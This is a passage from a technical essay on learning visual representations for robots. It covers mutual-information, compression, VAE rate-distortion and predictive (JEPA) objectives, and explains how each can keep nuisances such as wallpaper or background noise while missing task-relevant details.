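*Maximizing Incremental Information Entropy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) still states that minimising the InfoNCE loss is equivalent to maximising mutual information. But under the inequality it relies on, lowering the loss only raises a lower bound on the mutual information, which may itself stay the same, as it did with the invertible encoders. *Multimodal Datasets with Controllable Mutual Information* (2025) uses invertible networks to generate realistic data with known mutual information, which allows the question to be studied further. The property that makes mutual information a poor objective is useful here, because the networks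 can make the data look complicated without changing its mutual information.

### Choosing a reader

Tschannen and colleagues recommend looking for a measure that accounts for the observer's limits, and mention Xu and colleagues' usable information as one possibility. If the permitted readers, V, are all linear classifiers, usable information about the digit rises for the good encoders and falls for the sabotaged one, while mutual information stays constant.

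Usable information also helps with video. Xu and colleagues generated clips of digits that move according to fixed rules, so in principle any frame determines every other and all pairs of frames have the same mutual information. By measuring usable information with a neural network, they could still recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart. Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, and the guarantees on the estimate get stronger as the family V gets simpler.

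But the measure still depends on the choice of V, just as, according to *Use and usability* (2026), any format is usable only relative to assumptions about what will read it. Xu and colleagues trained features to hide sensitive attributes, such as race or gender, from one family of networks, and found that the features often revealed them to another. Conversely, if an engineer optimises a robot's encoder for linear readers but the robot's planner compares distances, the planner may be unable to use information that a linear reader could.

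As with a probe, somebody has to choose what the reader should predict, and naming the digit is already a task. Predicting the image itself avoids choosing a task but leads back to reconstruction. Xu and colleagues show that for linear readers with a fixed Gaussian error, usable information equals the variance that the reader can explain. If such a reader has to predict the image, principal component analysis finds the best representation of a given length, which gives the hall's lighting priority over the child. The reader could instead predict the true state of the scene. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) finds that a representation's ability to predict this state correlates with success at control, but someone still has to decide which parts of the world belong in the state.

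Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to avoid naming a task by limiting the observer's computing power. Their measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that such an observer can learn from a dataset, excluding whatever looks random to it. Camera noise would count for little, as would a photograph with shuffled pixels, despite its high entropy. However, epiplexity measures the value of data, so it doesn't directly score an encoder. Finzi and colleagues also note that it ignores whether the structure is relevant to a particular task, so a dataset full of intricate wallpaper could score well even if it never showed a child in a doorway.

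## Compression: image models that ignore their own code

Maximising mutual information pushes an encoder to keep as much as it can, including camera noise. Compression instead pushes it to keep less, on the view that good perception is a short description of the data. An encoder can shorten the description by exploiting regularities, such as objects that persist from one frame to the next, but noise has none.

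### Paying for the model

The *minimum description length* principle turns this into a rule for choosing models. To describe some data, first write down a model, then write down the data in a code designed for that model. The best model minimises the total:

length of the model + length of the data given the model

*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* describes a two-part code, which counts the bits needed to state a model plus the bits needed to record the data using that model. Suppose a robot's bump sensor fires in 100 of 1,000 steps. Recording each step separately takes 1,000 bits. A model of how often the sensor fires cuts this to 469 bits, plus about 5 to state the frequency, for a total of about 474. If the sensor fires in 500 steps, the same model needs about 1,005 bits, which is more than using no model. Choosing the shortest total therefore adds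 a parameter only when it saves more bits than it takes to state, which guards against fitting noise and helps a model generalise to new data.

Epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure from Finzi and colleagues, is the length of the first part when the model has to run within a time limit. They found that it tracks performance on later tasks, which is some evidence that description length is a guide to what is worth learning. However, *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that training an encoder requires a signal that takes little compute to calculate for each batch, and the usual ways of estimating epiplexity don't provide one.

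### Why the bottleneck needs a second variable

Description length scores a model of the data, not the representation that a policy will use. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, apply compression to the representation itself. Let X be the image, Z the representation and Y a second variable that determines what is relevant. The *information bottleneck* minimises

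I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y)

The first term counts the bits the representation keeps about the image, the second counts the bits it keeps about Y, and β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Tishby and colleagues give the example of recorded speech, where the representation should keep the words if Y is the transcript and the voice if Y is the speaker's identity.

Without Y, only I(Z;X) is left. Mutual information can't be negative, and a constant encoder brings it to 0, so the shortest code is the same for every image. This is collapse again, except that here it is exactly what the formula asks for. Using the image itself as Y doesn't help, because the formula then becomes

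(1 − β) I(Z;X)

The best encoder is constant when β is below 1 and keeps everything when β is above 1. At exactly 1, all encoders tie.

The task therefore enters through Y. In rate–distortion theory, the older approach, the engineer chooses how to measure the error that compression introduces. Tishby and colleagues object that choosing this measure arbitrarily means selecting features arbitrarily. Y can also be the future of the video, but Gulati and Nemenman (2026) show in *Contrast encodes inductive bias* that predictive encoders can then end up encoding noise that stays fixed throughout a recording.

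### Leaves and a blocked path

Suppose the household robot is in the garden. A short video contains a million bits about how the leaves moved and one bit about whether the path is blocked.

A lossless compressor must be able to restore the video exactly, so it keeps all 1,000,001 bits. These include the bit about the path, but nothing distinguishes it from the others, and it may be as hard to read as in a PNG file. Comparing models by file size also gives that bit little weight, because a model that shortens the description of the leaves by 1% saves 10,000 bits, while a perfect model of the path saves at most one.

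Which information a lossy compressor keeps depends on how it measures error. If it counts wrong pixels, as reconstruction does, it will keep the bit that records whether the path is blocked when a fallen tree fills a third of the image, but will probably drop it when the obstacle is a wire at ankle height. If it counts lost bits, dropping that bit adds a millionth as much error as dropping the details of the leaves.

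The information bottleneck solves the problem if the target variable Y is whether the path is blocked. Keeping that bit adds 1 to the penalty and β to the reward, so for any β above 1 the best representation records whether the path is blocked and nothing about the leaves. But choosing this Y means telling the robot in advance what to look for.

### Rate and distortion

The *variational autoencoder*, a widely used image model, combines compression with reconstruction and doesn't need Y. For each image x, its encoder assigns a probability e(z|x) to every possible code z, and the system draws one code at random according to these probabilities. Given that code, the decoder assigns a probability d(x|z) to every possible image. A third part, m(z), describes how common each code is overall.

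Together, m and d give each image a probability, p(x) = Σ m(z) d(x|z), where the sum runs over all codes. Training should make the real images probable, but the sum is too large to compute. Multiplying and dividing by e(z|x) turns it into an average over the codes that the encoder draws:

log p(x) = log E[ m(z) d(x|z) / e(z|x) ] ≥ E[ log ( m(z) d(x|z) / e(z|x) ) ]

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Reversing its sign and averaging over all images gives the training loss, which splits into two parts:

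loss = E[ log ( e(z|x) / m(z) ) ] + E[ −log d(x|z) ] = R + D

The *rate* R is the number of bits needed to send the code to someone who knows only m. The *distortion* D is the number of additional bits needed to specify the image once that person has the code.

Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, use this split to show what the loss fails to measure. The code can't contain more information about the image than it costs to send, so I(X;Z) ≤ R. The distortion can't be smaller than the uncertainty that the code leaves, which is H(X) − I(X;Z). Therefore

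H(X) − D ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ R, and so R + D ≥ H(X)

With flexible enough networks, the loss, R + D, can reach H(X) at any rate between 0 and H(X). The code can contain all the information about the image (R = H(X), D = 0), or it can contain none while the decoder models the images without it (R = 0, D = H(X)). In the garden, moving the path bit into the code adds 1 bit to the rate and takes 1 bit off the distortion, so minimizing the loss does not favor this change.

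In plain reconstruction, the decoder outputs a single best guess at the image, so it needs a code. But a more powerful decoder can generate an image pixel by pixel, basing the probabilities for each pixel on the pixels it has already generated. It can learn what images generally look like without using a code that describes the scene in front of the camera.

### A model that learned the data and not the code

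Alemi and colleagues tested this with data whose hidden cause they knew. The cause was a variable that took one of two values, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. They drew a number from a bell curve whose centre and spread depended on that value, then sorted the number into one of 30 bins. The model received only the bin, which carried 0.5 nats of information about the hidden variable.

A model with 30 possible codes, trained on the usual loss, reproduced the distribution of the data almost perfectly, but its rate was 0.0002 nats, so the code carried almost no information. The same model was then trained to minimise D + |0.5 − R|, which penalises any departure of the rate R from 0.5. It reproduced the data equally well with a rate of 0.4999 nats, and its codes formed two clusters with about 70% and 30% of the probability, matching the hidden variable. Dozens of random starting points gave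 essentially the same results.

Alemi and colleagues could set the target at 0.5 because they knew how their data were generated, though they say that reasonable targets are usually not hard to guess. But a target determines only how much information the code contains, not which information. Their data had one hidden variable, whereas in the garden an encoder could meet a target of 1 bit by recording either whether the path is blocked or whether one particular leaf moved left.

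On handwritten digits from MNIST, they trained 12 designs in 209 runs. The lowest loss, 80.2 nats, came from a model with a rate of 0. They also varied the weight β on the rate in one design with a powerful decoder, increasing it gradually during training. (This β multiplies the cost of the code, so here a higher value favours a shorter one.)

| β | Rate (nats) | Distortion (nats) | Total (nats) | What the code carried |
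| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Nothing; the decoder drew a 3 when given an 8 |
| 1.00 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Mainly the digit and the stroke width |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | The digit and its individual style |
| 0.10 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Nearly every pixel |

The first two models differ by only 0.3 nats in total, although one has an empty code and the other has a code that identifies the digit. The second model is also the strongest case for compression here, because its code discards most of the detail and keeps what a person would call the content. This may be because a pixel-by-pixel decoder can supply local detail itself and benefits most from information about the whole image. If so, the method is better suited to encoding digits than to encoding a child at the far end of a hall, because the child is a local detail in the image.

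### Work on ignored codes

When a model ignores its code, researchers call it *posterior collapse*. Alemi and colleagues' simple remedy is to set β below 1, which reduces the penalty for using the code. An older remedy is *free bits*, which *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) credits to Kingma and colleagues. It stops penalising a number in the code once that number's rate falls below a threshold, so lowering the rate further doesn't reduce the penalty. The 1-nat cutoff in DreamerV3 is a version of this. In the loss as Morihira and colleagues write it, the cutoff applies to the whole representation at each time step, so it doesn't prevent any particular part from going unused.

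Better training does not prevent collapse when the decoder assumes too much noise in the pixels. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the threshold. The code stops carrying information about the image when the assumed noise variance exceeds the variance of the data in every direction. In a linear model, the same comparison applies to each direction separately. In the hall, the lighting has a variance of 10.2, while the child's position has a variance of at most about 0.02 in any direction. A linear model whose decoder assumes a noise variance of 1 would therefore encode the lighting and lose the child's position, however long it trained.

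Newer remedies change the objective in other ways. *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2025) adds a "latent reconstruction" loss, inspired by functions that give different inputs different outputs. *Entropic Auto-Encoding via Implicit Free-Energy Minimization* (Aliahmadi, Babayan and van Anders, 2026) drops the explicit m(z) and trains a group of encoders on reconstruction alone. The resulting codes separate the MNIST digits without labels. *λ-VAE* (2026) equalises variances within the code. All of these methods can stop a code from being empty, but none distinguishes the path from the leaves.

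### Saying in advance what doesn't matter

Compression works very well when somebody can specify what to discard. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, consider all tasks whose answers don't change under a chosen set of transformations, such as small shifts or changes in brightness. They prove that predicting as well from the code as from the image, on every such task, takes

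H(M(X)) bits

where M(X) is a description that stays the same under those transformations but differs between images that they can't turn into each other. For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin and tasks that don't depend on the order, M(X) is the number of heads, and the requirement falls from 1,000 bits to about 6.

Dubois and colleagues then trained a general image compressor on this principle. On the ImageNet collection, its files were more than 1,000 times smaller than JPEGs, with no loss of classification accuracy. It also beat JPEG by a wide margin on other datasets it had not trained on. This is strong evidence that most of the bits in a photograph are useless for recognising what it shows. But for the ImageNet result, they treated images as equivalent if they would have the same caption. The caption "A garden path under trees" fits whether or not a wire crosses the path, so a robot relying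 on such a code could trip over the wire.

### Compressing states and rewards together

Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, tries to make compression useful for action by including rewards in the data to be encoded. He points out that for a robot with a camera, small differences between images are irrelevant when driving a car but matter a great deal when buying a painting that may be a copy. A map that kept every potentially interesting feature would have to keep everything, which would defeat its purpose.

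His method therefore compares maps Φ, each of which summarises the robot's history of observations, actions and rewards as a state. The cost of a map is

code length of the states, given the actions + code length of the rewards, given the states and actions + code length of Φ

The objective being minimised doesn't include the observations, so leaves add nothing to it unless the map puts them into the state. If the map has only one state, the states add nothing either, but the rewards are hard to predict. If the map uses the whole history as the state, no state ever repeats, so there is no way to learn what usually follows one. Hutter wants simple states mainly because they generalise, and secondarily because they save computation.

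He illustrates the code length with a stream of fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, in which the reward is twice the previous flip plus the current one. Each candidate map keeps the last k flips. After 1,000 steps, his formulas give about 2,015 bits for k = 0, 2,036 for k = 1, 1,096 for k = 2 and 1,279 for k = 3. The code is shortest for k = 2, the map that keeps exactly the two flips that determine the reward.

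But the cost can also be lowest for a map that is useless for action. Suppose the path is blocked or clear at random in every step, and the robot has spent 1,000 steps driving or waiting at random. Driving earns +1 if the path is clear and −1 if it is blocked, and waiting earns 0. Excluding the length of Φ, a map that records whether the path is blocked has a cost of about 1,072 bits, nearly all of them for the sequence of states. A map with a single state has a cost of about 518 bits, mostly for the rewards of the 500 or so drives. The single-state map has the lower cost, but the robot can't average more than 0 per step with it, although seeing the path would let it average 0.5. If the path changes only once in a hundred steps, the states take far fewer bits to encode, and the map that records the path has the lower cost, at about 134 bits.

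Hutter suspected that his objective penalises large sets of states too heavily, since it counts the bits needed to encode the states, which matter only as a means of predicting rewards. He proposed a second version that sums over all possible state sequences and encodes only the rewards. Under this version, both maps in the example of the randomly blocked path need about 500 bits for the rewards, and the map that records the path is still penalised for its additional parameters.

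Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) reported the first experiments with the method in *Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice*. They gave the states a weight of 0.1 and the rewards 0.9, and cut the penalty for parameters to a tenth. With these settings, the weighted total is about 105 when the path is recorded and about 452 when it is ignored, so the problem disappears. They expect the choice of weights to stop mattering when there is enough data, but it always matters in the path example, because the states take about twice as many bits as the rewards however long the record is. In *Consistency of Feature Markov Processes*, Sunehag and Hutter (2010) set out to prove that related criteria eventually choose only maps that are optimal for prediction. That result would not settle whether the maps are good for action.

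Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on four small problems, including a maze and a simplified form of poker. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and an agent can listen for it at a penalty to its reward, hearing correctly 85% of the time. The agent learned to listen twice before opening a door, and a third time if the first two results disagreed. The method matched the best competitor on most of the problems and took minutes where the competitor took hours. But the observations were a handful of symbols, which are much simpler than camera images.

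Five years after the original proposal, Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2014), in a review also titled *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, reported success on a wide variety of toy problems. They also warned that the code-length cost can require predicting features that have no bearing on the value of actions, which makes maps much larger than necessary. Their alternative scores a map by how accurately it supports estimates of those values, with a penalty for complexity. The rewards then determine what a map has to keep, and brevity only helps to choose between maps.

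## Predictive information: a moving dot on a fixed background

In the garden, a score based on prediction would favour the right bit. The next movement of a leaf is mostly random, so the video so far contains little information about it, but a path that is blocked now will probably still be blocked a second later. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, express this *predictive information*, which the past and the future share, in terms of entropy. If S(T) is the entropy of a stretch of data of length T, then a past of length T and a future of length T′ share

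I_pred = S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′)

Noise that is new in every frame adds the same number of bits per frame, so its contributions cancel.

Bialek and colleagues argue that acting takes time, so sensor data can guide an action only if they carry information about the state of the world when the action happens. As data accumulate over time, the fraction that is predictive approaches zero. But the argument shows only that useful information must be predictive, so some predictive information may be useless.

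Suppose the household robot records short clips, each in front of one of 1,024 equally likely wallpapers. In every frame a person is either in the doorway or not, and this changes from one frame to the next with a probability of one in four. The wallpaper has an entropy of 10 bits in the past frames, in the future frames and in both together, so its predictive information is 10 + 10 − 10 = 10 bits, however long the clip is. Only the latest frame helps predict whether the person will be in the doorway, and it gives 0.19 bits about the next frame, as with the two coins that land alike three times in four. The wallpaper therefore contributes about fifty times as much predictive information as the person.

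### Predicting the next representation

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, is a model that predicts the next representation instead of the next image. It has no decoder, so the encoder can leave out whatever is hard to predict, such as the leaves, but the loss needs something to prevent collapse.

One remedy is *VICReg*, short for variance-invariance-covariance regularization, which researchers first used for image classification. Its loss is a weighted sum of three terms. The prediction term is the average squared error in predicting the next representation. The variance term looks at each number in the representation separately. It takes the standard deviation s of that number over all the sequences in a training batch, at one time step, and adds

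max(0, γ − s)

where γ is the smallest spread that goes unpenalised. The covariance term, like the second sum in the Barlow Twins loss, penalizes numbers that rise and fall together. An alternative is to replace all three terms with InfoNCE, the matching game, in which the predicted representation has to find its partner among the encoded images. Either way, the loss favours a representation that varies a lot and is still easy to predict, which is roughly what high predictive information means.

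### How to score perfectly without seeing the dot

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, tested this approach on very simple videos. Each of their one million training sequences shows a blurred dot in a 28-by-28-pixel square for 17 steps. Between steps, a known action moves the dot by up to 14% of the square's width. They added noise to the videos, either random pixels or small photographs. The noise changed in every frame in some runs, while in others it stayed fixed within a sequence and differed only between sequences.

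After training, the model predicted the representations of the later steps from the first image and the 16 actions. A linear probe then tested whether the dot's position could be read from these predictions.

The fixed background noise has far more predictive information than the dot. Even if each pixel could take only 256 values, 784 random pixels would carry 6,272 bits from one frame to the next, while the dot's position, to the nearest pixel, carries fewer than 10.

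Sobal and colleagues show how an encoder can exploit this. Suppose it copies some of the noise values, n, and ignores the dot. The noise doesn't change within a sequence, so zₜ = zₜ₊₁ = n. Suppose also that the world model ignores the action and returns its input, g(z, a) = z. Then the prediction term is

‖g(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖² = ‖n − n‖² = 0

The variance term is zero if the noise has a standard deviation of at least γ, and the encoder can scale up fainter noise to reach that threshold. The covariance term is zero because the noise at each pixel is independent of the noise at every other pixel. The total loss is therefore zero, its lowest possible value, even though the representation contains nothing about the dot. The variance term doesn't prevent this because it only requires the representation to vary between sequences, which the copied noise does.

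InfoNCE has the same weakness. With enough candidates, its loss is lowest when matching representations are identical and the full set of representations is spread evenly over a sphere. Copied noise meets both conditions.

The experiments matched the derivation. Every method located the dot well when there was no noise or when the noise changed in every frame. When the noise was fixed, both JEPA variants failed. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because Sobal and colleagues tried 100 random training settings for every type and level of noise. Reconstruction worked in every condition as long as the brightest noise was at most 1.5 times as bright as the dot. A decoder has to draw the dot, so a representation that omits it can't get a perfect reconstruction score. However, JEPA handled changing noise without new settings, while reconstruction did much worse on random pixels until the researchers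 retuned it.

An encoder trained with inverse dynamics, where the action must be recovered from two successive representations, also located the dot in every condition. But a second test, with three dots in each image, showed what such an encoder misses. Known actions moved one dot, unknown actions moved another, and the third stayed still throughout the sequence. The table gives the typical error in locating each dot, as a fraction of the square's width.

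| Method | Dot moved by known actions | Dot moved by unknown actions | Stationary dot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with InfoNCE | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Trained on the true positions | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Random network weights | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
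| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

For the dot that the actions control, the VICReg encoder does worse than a network with random weights, so training removed information that had been available at the start. Inverse dynamics has the opposite problem. It finds the controlled dot and loses the stationary one, which could be a table that the robot must not hit. Only reconstruction comes close to the encoder trained on the true positions. (No method can follow the dot with unknown actions, because the first image doesn't determine where it goes.)

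These are toy videos, and Sobal and colleagues only conjecture that the same thing happens in realistic ones. For example, they suggest that a model trained on dash-cam footage could learn the cloud patterns, which are easy to predict, and neglect the other traffic.

### Comparing frames from the same video

Gulati and Nemenman reproduced the failure with the dot and then looked for it in a different kind of model. DySIB, the Dynamical Symmetric Information Bottleneck, compresses pairs of past and future frames while preserving the predictive information between them. They trained it on 1,000 real videos of a swinging pendulum, with and without added noise. The representation had only two numbers, so they could plot it. Without noise, the frames formed a ring, and each frame's position on the ring corresponded to the pendulum's angle. Noise that changed in every frame left the ring intact,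 but fixed noise broke it into clusters that corresponded to individual videos.

Both models learn through the matching game, with wrong candidates drawn from other videos, so the fixed pattern is enough to identify the right partner. In a batch of 128 clips with different wallpapers, the wallpaper alone could bring the estimate close to its ceiling of 7 bits. Encoding the person in the doorway would then add almost nothing to the estimate.

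The repair is to take the wrong candidates from other moments of the same video. All candidates then show the same wallpaper, so encoding it doesn't help to find the match, and the encoder has to represent something that changes. Gulati and Nemenman describe this as a change in the quantity being estimated. The original game estimates the predictive information between representations at a given time step, and the repaired one estimates

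I(Zₜ; Ẑₜ | video)

where Ẑₜ is the predicted representation. Once the video is given, there is no uncertainty left about its wallpaper, so the 10 bits become 0, while the doorway still counts for about 0.19.

With the repair, the probe's error for both the dot and the pendulum stayed close to that of an encoder trained on the true positions or angles, at every strength of fixed noise. This is good evidence that the choice of comparisons caused the failure, since the rest of the loss was unchanged.

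Some errors remain when the noise changes slowly. Gulati and Nemenman varied how long the noise pattern persists and found that the repaired method does worst when the noise persists for about the length of the video. Such noise changes enough to make the frames distinguishable but slowly enough to be predictable, much like the dot. A cloud's shadow crossing the floor during a short clip might have the same effect. Longer videos reduced the error but never eliminated it, and they didn't help at all with the original comparisons.

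The repair also needs videos in which the system visits many of its possible states, because the frames of a pendulum hanging still are all alike. If the pendulum swings through more than one full period, the method can push apart frames that show the same state. The repair works by changing the candidates in a matching game, so it has no obvious counterpart for losses that don't use one, such as VICReg.

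Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models*, tried same-video comparisons on a simulated robot arm that moves a cube. They started from LeWorldModel, Maes and colleagues' method, which pushes representations towards a Gaussian distribution. When they placed a different photograph behind the scene in each episode, LeWorldModel's planning success fell from 74% to 52%, although the arm, the cube and the actions were the same. A probe's error in estimating the cube's position rose from 1.3 to 10.5 centimetres.

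Adding a matching game within each episode raised success only to 56%. Success reached 78% when the training gave partial credit to candidates whose motion resembled that of the right answer, as measured by optical flow (the apparent movement of each pixel). In scenes with several objects and no artificial photographs, success was 14% for LeWorldModel, 34% with the matching game and 54% with partial credit. So same-video comparisons helped the planner, but by much less than the probe results for the dot and the pendulum might suggest. Partial credit also requires a still background, since moving leaves would distort the optical flow.

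### Why penalties on spread can't prevent it

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that uses several world models at different time scales. An appendix proves that VICReg and LeWorldModel's Gaussian penalty share a weakness that adjusting such penalties cannot remove.

The content of a video can be divided into three kinds. The background stays constant within an episode and can be read from a single frame, the foreground is what the robot controls, and the distractors move unpredictably whatever the robot does. An encoder has undergone *slow-feature collapse* if its output depends only on the background.

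Some penalties depend only on how the representations are distributed over the whole dataset, and not on their order in time. For any such penalty, Zhang, Terver and colleagues construct an encoder that uses only the background and brings both the penalty and the prediction loss to zero. The encoder first assigns each background a number between 0 and 1 so that all values are equally likely. It then converts these numbers to the distribution that makes the penalty zero. If that distribution is a standard bell curve, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.975 becomes 1.96. The representation never changes within an episode, so a world model that returns its input predicts it perfectly.

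The proof assumes that no single background has positive probability, which requires infinitely many backgrounds. A real dataset has finitely many, but a penalty computed on small batches couldn't distinguish thousands of scenes from infinitely many. If every episode has the same background, the construction fails and the penalty works as intended. This fits the cube experiment, where LeWorldModel had trouble only after the photographs were added.

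A theorem in the same appendix concerns which features of the world cause prediction error when they are represented. Let ν be the variance that remains in the next representation when the complete state of the world and the action are known. No world model can have an average prediction error below ν, and the error can be zero only if the current representation and the action determine the next representation. A representation of the fixed background meets this condition, but a representation of leaves that move at random does not.

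However, an arm that moves exactly as commanded meets this condition too. The theorem explains why an encoder drops unpredictable things, but not why it represents wallpaper rather than the arm. Zhang, Terver and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not determine which zero-loss solution an encoder learns, and attribute the outcome to tendencies of the training process. They also present the three-dot errors as following the order that the theorem predicts, but this is only partly right. Known actions fully determine where the controlled dot goes, so by the theorem, representing it should add no more loss than representing the stationary one. The VICReg encoder still found only the stationary dot, probably because returning the input is easier to learn than working out what each action does.

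Their own experiments used DROID, a collection of real videos of people remotely controlling robot arms in many places. They scored each planned arm movement by how closely it followed the human operator's, with 0% for not moving and 100% for a perfect match. Without an inverse-dynamics term, every run collapsed onto the background, and in runs that had trained for long enough, less than 2% of the variation in the representation occurred within episodes. With the term, the plans scored about 31%. A reward for any change between frames also stopped the collapse, but none of the resulting plans was clearly better than keeping the arm still.

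Things that move predictably, such as a clock or a fan, don't fit neatly into the division between background and distractors. The theory doesn't separate them from the background, since a representation of the clock can be predicted without error. Same-video comparisons don't remove the clock either. In a clip of 17 frames taken a second apart, the second hand is in a different place in every frame, so an encoder that represents only the clock can always find the right match.

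### A sign that never moves

Same-video comparisons remove the wallpaper on the assumption that whatever matters will change during the video. Suppose ceiling cameras film the robot in many corridors, half of which have a permanent "wet floor" sign. During the recordings the robot drives slowly and never slips. Later it has to cross the corridors as fast as it safely can.

Representing the sign adds up to 1 bit to the score when the candidates come from different videos, because the sign's presence in one frame predicts its presence in the next. It adds nothing when they all come from the same video, since either all of them show the sign or none do. With within-video comparisons, an encoder can therefore reach the best score even if it represents corridors with and without the sign identically. That encoder isn't sufficient for the task, because the right speed depends on whether the sign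 is there, and the robot will drive too fast on the wet floor or needlessly slowly on the dry one.

Returning to comparisons between videos doesn't solve this, because they reward encoding a poster on the wall as much as encoding the sign. Both are fixed within a video and differ between videos, so a representation with limited capacity might keep the poster instead of the sign.

An encoder trained with same-video comparisons can still learn to represent the sign. If the robot had slipped during the recordings, the sign would have helped to predict how far each action moved the robot. If the camera had been on the robot, the sign would have changed position in the image as the robot approached, and the objective would have rewarded the encoder for representing where the sign was, though not what it meant.

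A similar case comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a warehouse. *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (2025) reports that comparisons between different games produce representations dominated by fixed features such as the wall layout, and proposes learning representations that ignore them. But the walls determine which pushes are possible. A program can leave them out if it gets the legal moves from the game itself, but a robot whose policy receives only the representation would have no information about them.

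*MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in simple video games, using probes whose error is 0 for a perfect reading and 1 for one no better than guessing the average. In a version of *Pong*, LeWorldModel with its usual settings kept the scoreboard (error 0.003) but lost the ball (0.999). The researchers then applied the Gaussian penalty along time, so that the representation had to vary within each episode instead of between episodes, and tuned the settings. With these changes, the encoder kept the ball (0.022) but lost the scoreboard (1.002). In a game with a jumping dinosaur, the same change preserved the cactus that the dinosaur must clear but lost the colour of the sky. Applying the penalty along time differs from comparing frames from one video, but both methods favour whatever changes.

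Their own method rewards both kinds of content. It keeps the penalty between episodes and adds a second task, which is to predict an encoding of the difference between two successive frames from their representations. Every feature of all three games could then be read from the representations with an error below 0.1. In planning, the method's average success on four simulated control tasks with a fixed wood-grain background was 82%, compared with 20% for LeWorldModel.

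This is the most promising of the repairs, but the games are an easy case. Each has at most eight quantities to represent, not counting speeds, and the representation has 192 numbers, so nothing has to be left out. A real corridor has far more fixed detail, and requiring the encoder to keep some of it still doesn't favor the sign over the poster.

Gulati and Nemenman suggest mixing comparisons within and between videos based on what is known about the nuisances to suppress. They consider it an open question whether learning from video is feasible without either this knowledge or an extensive search over kinds of comparison.

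## Prediction with and without actions: the fruit-catching game

A robot has access to the motor commands it sent, which a video doesn't show. Rakelly and colleagues compare three objectives that treat those commands differently. Here, Z is the current representation, A is the action and Z′ is the next representation.

- *Forward information*: I(Z′; Z, A) = H(Z′) − H(Z′|Z, A)
- *State-only information*: I(Z′; Z) = H(Z′) − H(Z′|Z)
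- *Inverse information*: I(A; Z′|Z) = H(A|Z) − H(A|Z, Z′)

Forward information is high when the next representation varies a lot but the current one and the action predict it well. State-only information leaves out the action. Inverse information measures how much the next representation reveals about the action, beyond what the current one already did, and engineers usually raise it by training an inverse-dynamics model. The three are related by the chain rule for mutual information:

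I(Z′; Z, A) = I(Z′; Z) + I(A; Z′|Z)

Forward information is therefore the sum of the other two. Rakelly and colleagues prove that it is sufficient for every reward that depends on the state, but that neither of its two parts alone is sufficient for all such rewards.

### Four states in bits

Consider a world with four states and two actions.

| From | a₀ leads to | a₁ leads to |
| --- | --- | --- |
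| s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
| s₃ | s₂ | s₁ |
| s₁ or s₂ | s₀ | s₃ |

If the robot acts at random, it visits all four states equally often, so the next state has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the current state narrows the next one to two possibilities, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. State-only information is therefore 1 bit. Knowing the action as well leaves no uncertainty, so forward information is 2 bits.

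If the encoder merges s₀ and s₃, the merged symbol appears half the time and s₁ and s₂ a quarter of the time each, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. After the merged symbol, s₁ and s₂ are equally likely, and after either of those the merged symbol always follows, so the average uncertainty is 0.5 bits. State-only information is still 1 bit, because the entropy and the uncertainty have fallen by the same amount. But forward information falls to 1 bit, because knowing the action no longer helps: a₀ leads to s₁ from s₀ and to s₂ from s₃.

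If the encoder also merges s₁ and s₂, it has two symbols that alternate whatever the robot does. This representation is a clock, and its state-only information is still 1 bit.

| Encoder | State-only | Inverse | Forward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps all four states | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Merges s₀ and s₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clock | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Merges s₀ and s₁ | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |

Suppose reaching s₂ earns a reward of 1, and each attempt starts in s₀ or s₃ with equal probability and lasts one step. A policy that receives the full state can always succeed by taking a₁ in s₀ and a₀ in s₃. If the encoder merges s₀ and s₃, the policy must choose its action the same way in both, so it succeeds half the time.

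This example illustrates the counterexample with which Rakelly and colleagues prove that state-only information is insufficient. In their version, value iteration, a standard way to compute a policy, achieved a return of 0.5 with the merged representation and 1.0 with the full state. If the robot keeps moving instead of starting over, a policy that uses the merged representation can do well by luck, by always going to s₀ and then taking a₁. However, a model learned from the merged data assigns all actions the same value, so a planner could choose a₀ every time, and the robot would then reach s₂ at most once.

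Rakelly also describes a car that can reach a city by turning left and then right, or right and then left. An encoder can merge the two places the car reaches after its first turn without losing any state-only information, but the encoder's output then doesn't determine which way the car should turn next.

### A traffic light the car can't change

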